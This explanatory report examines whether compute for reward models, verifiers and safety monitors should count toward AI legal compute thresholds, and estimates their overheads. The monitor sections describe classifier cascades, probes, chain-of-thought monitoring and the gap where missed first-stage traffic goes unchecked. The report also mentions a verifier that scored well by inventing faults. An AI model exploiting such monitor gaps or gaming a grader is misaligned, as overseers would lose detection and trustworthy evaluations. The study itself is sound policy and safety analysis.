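# Whether the compute of auxiliary models should count toward AI compute thresholds

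## What compute thresholds measure and what auxiliary models do

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law places extra duties on the developer of an AI model. The computation is the arithmetic that computers perform to produce the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks to society at large, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

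Compute thresholds took shape when most of the computation behind a model went into one large training run. Developers now use auxiliary models to help build and supervise a main model. One may score the main model's answers so that it learns to give better ones, another may read its conversations for signs of misuse, and a third may turn its internal activity into something a researcher can read. Training and running these auxiliary models also takes computation, and rules and proposals disagree on whether it belongs in the total that decides the main model's legal status. How much this disagreement matters depends largely on how much computation the auxiliary models use.

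### Counting operations

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Text enters it as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. For each token that passes through, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a public data page, counts such a pair as two FLOP, in line with the way chip makers state the speed of their products. Running a model with N parameters over D tokens therefore costs about

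inference compute ≈ 2 × N × D

Training costs more because the computer has to learn from each prediction as well as make it. After the forward pass comes a backward pass, which works out how the error would change with each layer's inputs and with each layer's parameters. Each of those two calculations costs about as much as the forward pass did. That adds 4N per token to the original 2N:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

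In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) tested the training formula on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra work for long passages of text, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP. The difference of about 6% is small compared with the distance between thresholds, which are a factor of ten or more apart. Some models use only part of their network for each token, and for these N is the number of parameters active for a given token.

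If the same model handles a question and answer totaling 1,000 tokens, it uses 2 × 405 billion × 1,000, or 8.1 × 10^14, FLOP. Matching the training run would take about 47 billion such exchanges. Inference takes a third as much compute per token as training, so a model's inference compute equals its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. A model that reads every conversation on a popular service may reach that point quickly, while one that answers occasional questions may never reach it.

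Inference also happens during training. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, learned by playing against itself, and before each move it ran its network many times to search through possible continuations. Erben and colleagues estimate that this search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while learning from the move took about 10^11. Running the network therefore accounted for well over 99% of the training compute, so a rule that counted only the compute used to adjust the network would have missed nearly all of it.

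A second way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of top speed they actually reached. Speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s), which is easy to confuse with FLOP, the total number of operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which has the same main title as the European study, gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip. At 312 trillion operations per second, the chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips at full speed, but language model training typically reaches 20% to 60% of full speed.

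The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two, but they treat auxiliary models differently. A hardware count covers everything that ran on the chips, including a model that ran alongside the main one to grade answers. Erben and colleagues warn that it cannot separate the two models' compute when they share a chip. The parameter formula leaves the grader out unless someone adds it to the calculation. If the developer rents the grader from another company over the internet, both methods are hard to apply, because the chips belong to someone else and the parameter count is often secret.

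### Why laws count training compute

Heim and Koessler made the original extended case for using training compute as a regulatory measure, and it rests on a chain of correlations. Models trained with more compute tend to reach a lower "loss", meaning that they predict text with less error. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks, and more capable models can do more harm, through misuse or because people rely on them more heavily.

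Training compute is useful to regulators because it is available early, though many other measures also track risk, some of them more closely. A developer planning a run on tens of thousands of chips has to estimate the compute beforehand, so the figure exists before the model does. Outsiders can also check it, since a company that rents out chips knows roughly how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or design. Heim and Koessler add that a developer cannot easily evade a threshold by using less compute, because with a given method that produces a weaker model. A compute threshold also spares small developers, because large runs are expensive. On Heim and Koessler's fairly optimistic assumptions about rental prices, the chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and those for 10^26 about $70 million, before any salaries.

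They concluded that compute is a "very crude" proxy for risk, so a threshold should act as an initial filter that picks out the models that deserve a closer look. Tests of each model then determine which safeguards it needs. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study requested by California's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) similarly called thresholds in general "often imperfect but necessary tools".

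The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk starting at 10^25 FLOP. US state laws on the most advanced models, including California's SB 53, use 10^26 FLOP, which first appeared in a 2023 federal executive order that has since been rescinded.

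Leading models now fall both above and below the American threshold. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the highest estimate for any model was about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26, according to IT之家's news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, the company has recommended that regulators lower the threshold to 10^25. Counting auxiliary compute might push a model over a threshold if it is just below, but will rarely make a difference for a model far from one.

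The original case for thresholds offers little guidance on auxiliary models because it rests on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in that stage. They wrote that later adjustments usually took around 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model. The loss in the scaling laws also comes from pre-training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Many auxiliary models are used during reinforcement learning. The best evidence that compute tracks capability therefore concerns a part of training in which they play a small role, and it would be a mistake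 to treat it as evidence about the compute used by a grader.

### The jobs of auxiliary models

Some auxiliary models supply a training signal, meaning that their output changes the main model's parameters. The best known is the reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which one they would prefer. The main model then trains toward answers that score highly. A verifier judges whether an answer, or one step of an argument, is correct. Many verifiers are ordinary programs that run code or compare two numbers and use almost no compute, but the ones at issue here are models. A value function estimates, partway through a task, how much reward the main model will likely receive, so that training can strengthen the moves that turned out better than expected. Because it usually learns during the same run as the main model, it takes about 6 FLOP per parameter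 per token, compared with 2 for a finished reward model. A teacher is a model whose outputs the main model learns to imitate.

A single recipe can involve several of these at once. Erben and colleagues describe how the Allen Institute for AI refined Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama. The developers collected a set of prompts and generated answers with both their own model and a pool of outside models. Another capable model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, graded the answers for usefulness, and the developers paired better answers with worse ones. They then trained their model to favour the better answer in each pair, using a frozen earlier copy, the reference model, to keep it from drifting too far. In that last step, each token takes 6N operations for the model being trained and 2N for the frozen copy, so a quarter of the arithmetic is auxiliary. That share is large, but the stage uses very little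 compute compared with pre-training. The calculation also leaves out the outside models and the grader, which ran earlier.

While a model is running, a monitor reads what users type, what the model replies or what it does as an agent on a computer, and flags or blocks what looks harmful. It does not change the main model's parameters. The compute a monitor uses grows with traffic for as long as the main model stays in use, so nobody can know the total at release.

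Interpretability tools and evaluation models inspect the main model. The most common trained interpretability tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that takes the long list of numbers inside a language model at a given moment and rewrites it as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. It learns to rebuild the original numbers from as few features as it can. Many of the features match recognisable ideas, such as a place name or a mistake in computer code. Building a sparse autoencoder takes compute both to run the main model over a great deal of text and record its activity, at 2N operations per token, and to train the autoencoder on the recordings. Evaluation models set tests for the main model or mark its answers, and their output goes into a report.

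This sorting is by function, and one model can serve two functions. For example, a developer might have a classifier with 8 billion parameters that estimates how likely an answer is to help someone make a weapon. The classifier serves as a monitor if it screens a chatbot's answers before they reach the public and blocks those that score too high. The developer can also run it during the chatbot's training and subtract its estimate from the reward. It then serves as a reward model, because the chatbot learns to avoid whatever the classifier penalises. The classifier has the same parameters in both uses and needs the same compute to read a 1,000-token exchange, about 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP. A rule that counts training signals but leaves out monitoring would have to count the classifier's compute in the second use and not the first, and an inspector could not tell the two uses apart by examining the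 classifier alone.

### Three ways the compute could count

The question of whether auxiliary compute "counts" combines separate questions that can have different answers. One is whether a regulator should add it to the main model's total. If so, another is which part to add: the compute used to run the auxiliary model for the main model's benefit, the compute used to train the auxiliary model, or both.

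Whether an auxiliary model crosses a threshold itself is a separate question. GPT-4o was already a product with millions of users when Tülu's developers used it as a grader, and its legal status did not depend on Tülu's. Developers often make a reward model by training a copy of a large language model a little further, so a reward model may exceed 10^25 FLOP from the start if the law counts the compute of the model it came from.

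Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log all the computation it uses and publish a breakdown checked by an outside auditor. Companies would count hours of chip time and would not need to assign each hour to a particular main model. In their example, a company uses 4% of its compute for classifiers that look for misuse and 64% for capabilities research. A cap on how much compute a company may use, or on what it may use it for, would need the same kind of accounts. Some such figures are already public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives Anthropic's own estimate for one week of its research and development.

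A hypothetical example shows how counting a verifier's compute can determine whether a main model crosses a threshold. Suppose the main model takes 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and its developer also builds a verifier that takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train and 4 × 10^24 to run during the main model's training. Without the verifier, the main model is below the American threshold of 10^26. Adding the compute used to run the verifier brings the total to 9.9 × 10^25, which is still below the threshold. Adding the verifier's training compute as well brings it to 1.01 × 10^26, which is above. The verifier alone is well above the European figure of 10^23 for general-purpose models, which applies if it can generate language, but far below 10^25. A company-wide report would include all of this compute whether or not either model crossed a threshold, along with any compute the verifier used after the main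 model's release.

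## How much compute verifiers and reward models use

The figure of 4 × 10^24 FLOP for running the verifier in that example was invented. A real verifier's compute depends mostly on its size relative to the main model, how often it checks each answer and how much text each check involves. Developers seldom publish all three, but a short formula shows what the published figures imply.

### One step of reinforcement learning

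In one step of reinforcement learning, the main model writes an answer, a verifier scores it, and the training software adjusts the main model's parameters. Suppose the main model has N parameters and its answer is T tokens long. By the formulas for inference and training, writing the answer costs 2NT operations and learning from it costs 6NT. If the verifier has V parameters and checks the answer k times, at U tokens per check, the checking costs 2kVU. U includes the tokens the verifier reads as well as any it writes. The verifier's share of the step is therefore

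share = 2kVU / (8NT + 2kVU)

The table shows three cases in which each check involves as many tokens as the answer (U = T). Operations are in multiples of NT.

| Verifier | Writing | Checking | Updating | Verifier's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size as the main model, one check | 2 | 2 | 6 | 20% |
| Same size as the main model, eight checks | 2 | 16 | 6 | 67% |
| A tenth of the main model's size, one check | 2 | 0.2 | 6 | 2.4% |

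A verifier the same size as the model being trained accounts for half of the training step's compute when it checks each answer four times. For example, a model with 32 billion parameters uses about 2.6 × 10^15 FLOP to write and learn from a 10,000-token answer, and each check by a verifier of the same size adds 6.4 × 10^14 FLOP.

The formula ignores the question's tokens and the extra computation that long passages require. It assumes that the verifier is already trained and is no longer being updated. N and V include only active parameters.

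This calculation also assumes that the main model trains exactly once on every answer it writes, which is often untrue. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Olmo 3 on groups of answers to the same question. It removed any group whose answers all earned the same reward, because the model could learn nothing from it, and sampled other groups to keep the batch full (*Olmo 3*, 2025). If half of all answers go unused, the average compute for the update falls from 6NT to 3NT, and the share used by a single check from an equal-sized model rises from 20% to 29%.

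Many recipes run each answer through the main model again to record the probability of each token. One such pass adds 2NT of compute and lowers the share from 20% to 17%. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes two Cantonese-language models, calculating these probabilities took 16% of the time in the first stage of reinforcement learning for the smaller model and 28% for the larger.

### Verifiers in published systems

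A mathematical proof can reach a true conclusion by faulty steps, so a program that compares final answers cannot grade it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes a verifier that lists a proof's faults and scores it 1, 0.5 or 0, and a main model that learns from those scores. The Chinese company DeepSeek started the main model from the verifier's parameters, so the two are the same size. During training, the main model wrote a proof and then assessed it, and the verifier checked the proof and the assessment separately. If each check involved as many tokens as the main model had written, the verifier accounted for a third of the training step's compute.

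At first, the verifier could earn full marks by giving the right score while inventing faults, so DeepSeek trained a second verifier to judge whether the faults were real. In the last two rounds of training, both kinds of check were used to label new proofs automatically, replacing human labeling. The verifier analyzed each proof n times, and each analysis that found a fault was checked m times. If every analysis finds a fault, a proof requires n + nm checks, which would be 72 if n and m were both 8. The paper's main text doesn't give the values of n and m, or a total for tokens or compute.

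Checking took an even larger share of compute after training. For the hardest competition problems, the model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, 4,096 analyses in all, before it began to revise the best proofs. Because no parameters change during this search, writing a proof takes 2NT operations, and its 64 analyses take 128NT if each is as long as the proof. Checking would then account for more than 98% of the operations. With this method, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90. The search adds to training compute only if a developer later trains a model on the resulting proofs.

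A reward model can also be much larger than the main model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano has 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active for each token, according to its full name in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). To train it to give answers people prefer, Nvidia used a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes this as a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before it gives scores. The older type of reward model reads an answer and outputs a single number.

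For each question, the main model wrote 16 answers and the reward model compared them in pairs. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 comparisons, which Nvidia considered too many. Its developers instead arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with the next, which took 16 comparisons, or one per answer. With k = 1, V = 22 billion and N = 3 billion, the reward model's share is 44U / (24T + 44U). That is 65% if a comparison involves as many tokens as an answer, and 15% if it involves a tenth as many. The reward model received only the final answers, without the reasoning that led to them, so U may well have been smaller than T.

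Comparing all pairs would have raised the figure from 65% to 93%. Nvidia did compare all pairs for a later model, according to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), again using a reward model built on the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3.

Pairwise comparison uses a lot of compute even when the reward model is no larger than the main model, because each comparison involves two answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to rank answers from a main model of the same size in a double-elimination tournament, where an answer drops out after two losses. Such a tournament needs just under two matches per answer. If the reward model reads both answers in full in each match, the reading alone takes nearly half of the training step's compute, not counting any reasoning the reward model writes.

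Scoring answers one at a time takes less compute, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends it for most reinforcement learning partly for that reason. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) used a public reward model with 8 billion parameters to train main models with 4 billion and 8 billion. If the reward model reads each answer once, that accounts for about a third of the compute in a training step for the 4-billion model and a fifth for the 8-billion model.

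Some recent systems have no separate verifier. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the main model itself judges answers to tasks that lack a simple test, and that training improves its judging along with its answering. If training covers every judgment, the compute is 8NU for a judgment of U tokens and 8NT for an answer of T tokens, so judging takes half of the total when the two are equally long. This compute is hard to call auxiliary because all of it runs through the main model's own parameters.

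Checking answers takes almost no compute when a program can do it. In the first stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, computing the rewards took 0.003 hours, or about 11 seconds, over 150 steps. But models may have done a lot of work beforehand. For the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an AI coding agent built 9,220 science tasks, each with a program to grade the answers. The agent had another model attempt each task four times to measure its difficulty, and a third model reviewed the finished task. When a main model trains on these tasks, V and the verifier's share are both zero, even though language models built and audited all the grading programs.

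Some of the most successful verifiers have little public documentation. OpenAI's researchers credited a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to an article by the research organization Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff. The article describes the compute behind reward models as substantial but gives no size or compute figure for OpenAI's verifier.

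### Operations and chip time

Most published measurements are in chip time, which can differ greatly from operations. A model writes one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that time fetching parameters from memory. Reading is faster because the chip can process many tokens at once. In the formula, writing accounts for a quarter of the main model's operations and updating for three quarters. The training setup in *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reverses those proportions in hardware, using 24 chips to write answers and 8 to update the model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) found that writing answers took 87% of the energy in the final training stages of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

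A verifier that mainly reads therefore tends to account for a smaller share of chip time than of operations. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) reports that, in a small run on eight chips, adding a reward model lengthened the average step from 121.6 to 131.6 seconds, or by 8%. Adding a generative reward model lengthened it by 6%. The estimates in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) are similar, though they concern models that had already been trained. Three models took 48 to 60 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) to write 92,160 answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters took 4 to 6 GPU-hours to score them.

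Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, measured a much larger share. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters to answer medical, legal and financial questions. Medical answers had to meet about 12 criteria on average, and the verifier judged up to three at a time, so it processed each conversation about four times. With Google's Gemma 4 26B as the verifier, this took about 5,500 tokens per answer, 98% of them input, and 0.51 seconds on an H100 chip. At that rate, verifying the 96,000 answers of a full run takes about 14 GPU-hours. Training the largest main model took about 24 GPU-hours, so the verifier accounted for roughly 37% of the total.

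A more expensive verifier did not reliably produce a better main model. On the medical test, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.33 before training, 0.45 after training with Gemma 4 26B and 0.46 with the much more expensive Grok 4.20. When another copy of the 8-billion-parameter model served as the verifier, the score fell to 0.11. Plesner and colleagues tested only small models and did not repeat runs to measure chance variation, but their results give reason to doubt that a verifier's compute indicates how much capability it adds. Researchers were already interested in small verifiers in 2024, when Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models to write solutions that much smaller verifiers could check.

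Verifiers can use a large share of the compute for reinforcement learning and still account for a small share of a model's total. Morrison and colleagues report 1.12 million GPU-hours for the base of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and 96,561 for the later stages that produced the reasoning model. Their summary has no separate entry for verifiers. If verifiers had used a fifth of the compute in the later stages, they would have made up 1.6% of the total, and if they had used two thirds, 5.3%. Reinforcement learning can also take a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that it used a fifth as much compute as pre-training for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. In a run with those proportions, verifiers that used a fifth or two thirds of the reinforcement learning compute would make up about 3% or 11% of the total. Epoch AI also reports that developers had been increasing reinforcement learning compute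 about tenfold every three to five months, far faster than pre-training compute. If verifier compute grows at the same rate, it will become a larger share of the total.

### What a verifier inherits from earlier training

So far the figures cover only running the verifier. Training it has a cost too, which depends on where its parameters came from.

The further training that turns a general language model into a reward model usually takes little compute. The reward models in *LongRM* (2025), with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each took at most 36 hours on eight A100 chips. At the chips' top speed, that is 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Pre-training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as were used for Llama 3.1 405B, takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 2,000 times as much. The reward model starts from the weights that such a run produces and could not judge answers without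 them. Its training compute is above the European Commission's figure of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models only if the pre-training is counted.

All the compute used to train a verifier from scratch is new. Training one with a billion parameters on a trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP. That is almost 20 times the new compute of the reward model with 8 billion parameters, but less than a hundredth of that model's total when the inherited run is included. Which of the two uses more compute therefore depends on whether inherited compute counts.

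When the verifier and the main model come from the same base model, as DeepSeek's did, adding their training compute together counts the base model's compute twice. Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses 10^24 FLOP to turn one copy into a verifier and another 10^24 to turn a second copy into the main model. The developer has used 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total. But each model's full training compute is 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and adding the two gives 1.22 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold. A rule that includes inherited compute would have to count each training run once, however many models are built on it.

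If a verifier is built from another company's model, counting that model's pre-training doesn't count any compute twice, but it may add more compute than the main model's own pre-training used. Nvidia's reward model has about seven times as many active parameters as Nemotron 3 Nano, so its pre-training would have taken about seven times as much compute on the same amount of text.

The further training can also take substantial compute. Nvidia used reinforcement learning for the reward model too, and each step involved 1,024 judgments that took 8VU of compute each. The finished reward model then made 2,048 comparisons in each step of the main model's training, at 2VU each. If judgments were equally long in both stages, each step of training the reward model took twice as much compute as running it during a step of the main model's training.

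These calculations leave out versions that a developer tried and discarded. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs made up 91% to 93% of the GPU-hours for reinforcement learning in the Olmo 3 family, partly because the developers tried different reward designs.

### When several main models share a verifier

A developer that uses one verifier for several main models trains it only once, but still has to run it on each main model's answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* used one public reward model for two main models. Plesner and colleagues used Gemma 4 26B, without further training, for main models of three sizes.

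There is no obvious way to divide a verifier's training compute among the main models it helps train. If a verifier took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train and is used for four main models, an equal split assigns 5 × 10^23 FLOP to each. Assigning all of it to the first model adds nothing to the other three models' totals, while assigning the full amount to each counts the same training four times. An equal split also depends on the number of main models, which the developer may not know when it releases the first one. If anyone can download a reward model, nobody ever knows how many main models it was used to train.

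Developers can share a verifier across models only while it remains reliable on each new model's answers. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* cites an experiment in which a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% after researchers randomly replaced some words in the answers. The survey concludes that developers must either train a new reward model for each new setting or accept poor performance.

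A verifier can also need more training to keep up with its main model. As DeepSeek's main model improved, it wrote proofs with faults that the verifier could miss in a single attempt, and the company retrained the verifier on such proofs. Each round of retraining served one main model, so all the compute it used should count toward that model's total.

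## How much compute monitors use

A verifier's work usually ends when the main model's training does, but a monitor keeps running while the model is in use. It is therefore useful to measure a monitor's compute as a percentage of the compute used to run the main model. Published figures range from about 1% to about 24%, mostly because of differences in how the monitors are designed.

### The main designs

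The simplest monitor is a small classifier, a language model retrained to score how harmful a text is. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair that Anthropic built for its Claude models. One reads the user's prompt, and the other estimates, after each token of Claude's answer, whether the finished answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set level, the software cuts the answer off. Anthropic trained both classifiers on examples that language models wrote from a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden content.

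A probe monitors a model without running a second one. As the main model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, takes about 377,000 FLOP per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion FLOP per token, or about 21,000 times as much.

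A developer can also retrain only the last part of the main model and reuse the computation of the earlier layers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, using a Claude 3 Sonnet model to detect requests about biological weapons. Retraining only the last layer produced a classifier that used an assumed 4.25% of the main model's compute and did about as well as a separate classifier that used 25%. A probe used an assumed 0.1%, and its performance fell between that of separate classifiers that used 2% and 9%. The assumed figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the real architecture secret.

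The monitors that use the most compute are large language models that read a transcript and reason in writing about whether anything in it breaks a rule. The transcript may cover hours of an agent's work, including its commands, their results and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before it acts. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Monitoring it also takes more compute, because the monitor has more text to process.

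A cascade runs a monitor that uses little compute on all traffic, then runs a stronger one that uses more compute only on what the first one flags. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to 2001 work on finding objects in images, where a first step that used little compute ruled out most of the negative examples. Because a flag only leads to a second check, the developer can set the first monitor to flag generously. *Exstill* (2026) notes the drawback that the stronger monitor never checks traffic the first one fails to flag.

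A single probe can work as a cascade too. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) describes one that starts with a simple weighted sum and calculates more complex terms only when the result is uncertain. On Gemma 3 27B, it was about as accurate as the full calculation and used a fraction of the compute.

### Calculating the running cost

A monitor's running cost, relative to the main model's, is

relative cost = f × (V / N) × (U / T)

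Here f is the fraction of traffic the monitor checks, V and N are the active parameter counts of the monitor and the main model, U is the number of tokens the monitor processes per exchange it checks, and T is the number of tokens the main model generates per exchange. Both models use about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, so that factor cancels.

Suppose a 20-billion-parameter monitor reads everything a 400-billion-parameter main model writes. Then f and U/T are both 1, and the monitor uses 5% as much compute as the main model. For a 1,000-token answer, the main model uses 8 × 10^14 FLOP and the monitor uses 4 × 10^13.

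Now suppose the developer instead uses a cascade. The first stage uses 1% as much compute as the main model and flags 2% of the traffic, which goes to a monitor as large as the main model. The total is 1% + 2% × 1 × 1, or 3%. That is less than the small monitor's 5%, even though the second-stage monitor is twenty times the size. If the first stage flagged 10% of the traffic, the total would be 11%. If it flagged 2% but the large monitor wrote two tokens of reasoning for every token it read, U/T would be 3 and the total would be 7%.

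The token ratio is easy to get wrong because the main model reads tokens as well as writing them. If a user pastes in a 3,000-token document and gets a 1,000-token answer, a monitor that reads both processes 4,000 tokens. Dividing by only the 1,000 tokens generated puts the small monitor's compute at 20% of the main model's. But the main model also had to process the document, and including those tokens in T makes the figure 5% again, which is the fairer comparison of operations. The choice matters because input makes up the vast majority of the tokens processed, as Cunningham and colleagues note in their study of re-use.

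Monitoring an agent can take much more compute if the monitor rereads the whole transcript after every action. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions, each of which adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript. The small monitor would process 1,275,000 tokens for a transcript of 50,000, and its compute would rise from 5% to about 128% of the agent's. Caching can avoid nearly all of this increase by storing the monitor's intermediate results so that it processes only the new tokens.

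The number of operations is also a poor guide to monetary cost. Reading a token usually costs less than writing one for the same number of FLOP, because a chip that reads 1,000 tokens together can use each parameter 1,000 times per fetch from memory. Serving many users at once narrows the gap, since each fetch then helps write a token for every user.

OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* lists a monitor model that OpenAI released for anyone to use at $0.075 per million tokens read and $0.30 per million written. Writing a token therefore costs four times as much as reading one, although both take about 7.2 billion FLOP, based on the 3.6 billion active parameters given on Microsoft's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* page. If the same price ratio held for the main model, a monitor that only reads and uses 5% as many operations as the main model would add about 1.25% to the cost of writing the answers.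 A monitor that reasons at length would lose much of that discount because it also writes many tokens.

### Published overheads for chatbots

The first Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the main model. The two classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues calculated the figure by applying estimated costs per input and output token to a random sample of user queries, so it is closer to a measure of cost than a count of operations. In automated tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model past its safety training, the model blocked 95% of attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers also raised the share of ordinary conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points.

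An earlier prototype used two classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to guard the same model. One read the prompts and the other read the answers, so by the formula they would together have taken about as many operations as the main model. Moving to the smaller Haiku saved most of that compute but weakened detection, since larger classifiers detected more when Sharma and colleagues trained five sizes on the same data.

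The 2026 version reduced the compute needed much further. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four systems, with testers trying to get detailed answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table gives each system's compute relative to the first, the number of serious breaches per million test queries, and the share of real traffic it refused.

| System | Design | Relative compute | Breaches per million | Traffic refused |
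|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Small classifier reads everything, larger one about 10% | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | Probe checks everything, classifier reads about 5.5% | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

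The breach rates are based on very few cases, from thirteen for the previous generation down to one for the production system. The compute figures are more reliable, and the formula reproduces them. In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier is a third of the size of the second and reads all traffic, so it uses a third of the compute that running the second on all traffic would. The second reads a tenth of the traffic, so it uses a tenth of that compute. The first stage therefore accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, of the total, which matches what Cunningham and colleagues report. The second stage's 23% comes to 6.4 on the table's scale. If it read 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, it would use 3.5, which is the production system's total, so the probe adds almost nothing.

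Part of the saving came from updating the exchange classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5 and from the software improvements that came with the update. Together they cut the classifier's compute use by a factor of three before any cascade was added.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the production system's overhead at roughly 1% if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The fall from 23.7% to 1% partly reflects a change of baseline, because the first figure is relative to a Sonnet model and the second to a model from Anthropic's larger and more expensive Opus line. The same monitor has a lower percentage overhead when the main model is larger. The table avoids this problem by using the same baseline for every system.

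OpenAI has reported a much higher figure for monitors that reason. Its internal Safety Reasoner reads a written policy and the text to be judged, then works out in writing whether the text complies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. This is a share of the total, while Anthropic's figures are percentages added to the main model's compute. If the other 84% all went to running the main model, safety reasoning added about 19% to that model's compute.

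The 16% figure is also a peak. OpenAI often begins a launch with stricter policies and relatively large amounts of compute for checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the risks are. It already uses cascades to limit the compute this takes. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers pick out the relevant content, and the Safety Reasoner reviews only that.

More compute does not always improve detection. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, with 21 billion and 117 billion parameters. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that both scored 82.9% on the company's own moderation test, using a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On ToxicChat, a public test, the smaller model scored 79.9% and the larger 79.3%. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples can still do better than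 either. The method and the training data can evidently matter more than size, although larger classifiers detected more in Anthropic's experiment, where only size varied.

### Monitoring coding agents

The newest monitors watch agents that write and run code, including those that AI companies use for their own research. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a monitor approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many actions, such as searching files or editing them inside the project folder, never reach the monitor. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which first produces a single yes-or-no token. If that token flags the action, the same model checks the action again, this time reasoning in writing.

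This monitor is a large model, so V/N is high, but its design keeps the other terms of the formula low. The monitor receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, without the agent's explanations or the often long results. Anthropic found that including the rest made the monitor worse at recognizing actions that went too far. The second look uses the same input except for the final instruction, so reading it takes little compute with caching. Most of the added compute goes into writing the reasoning.

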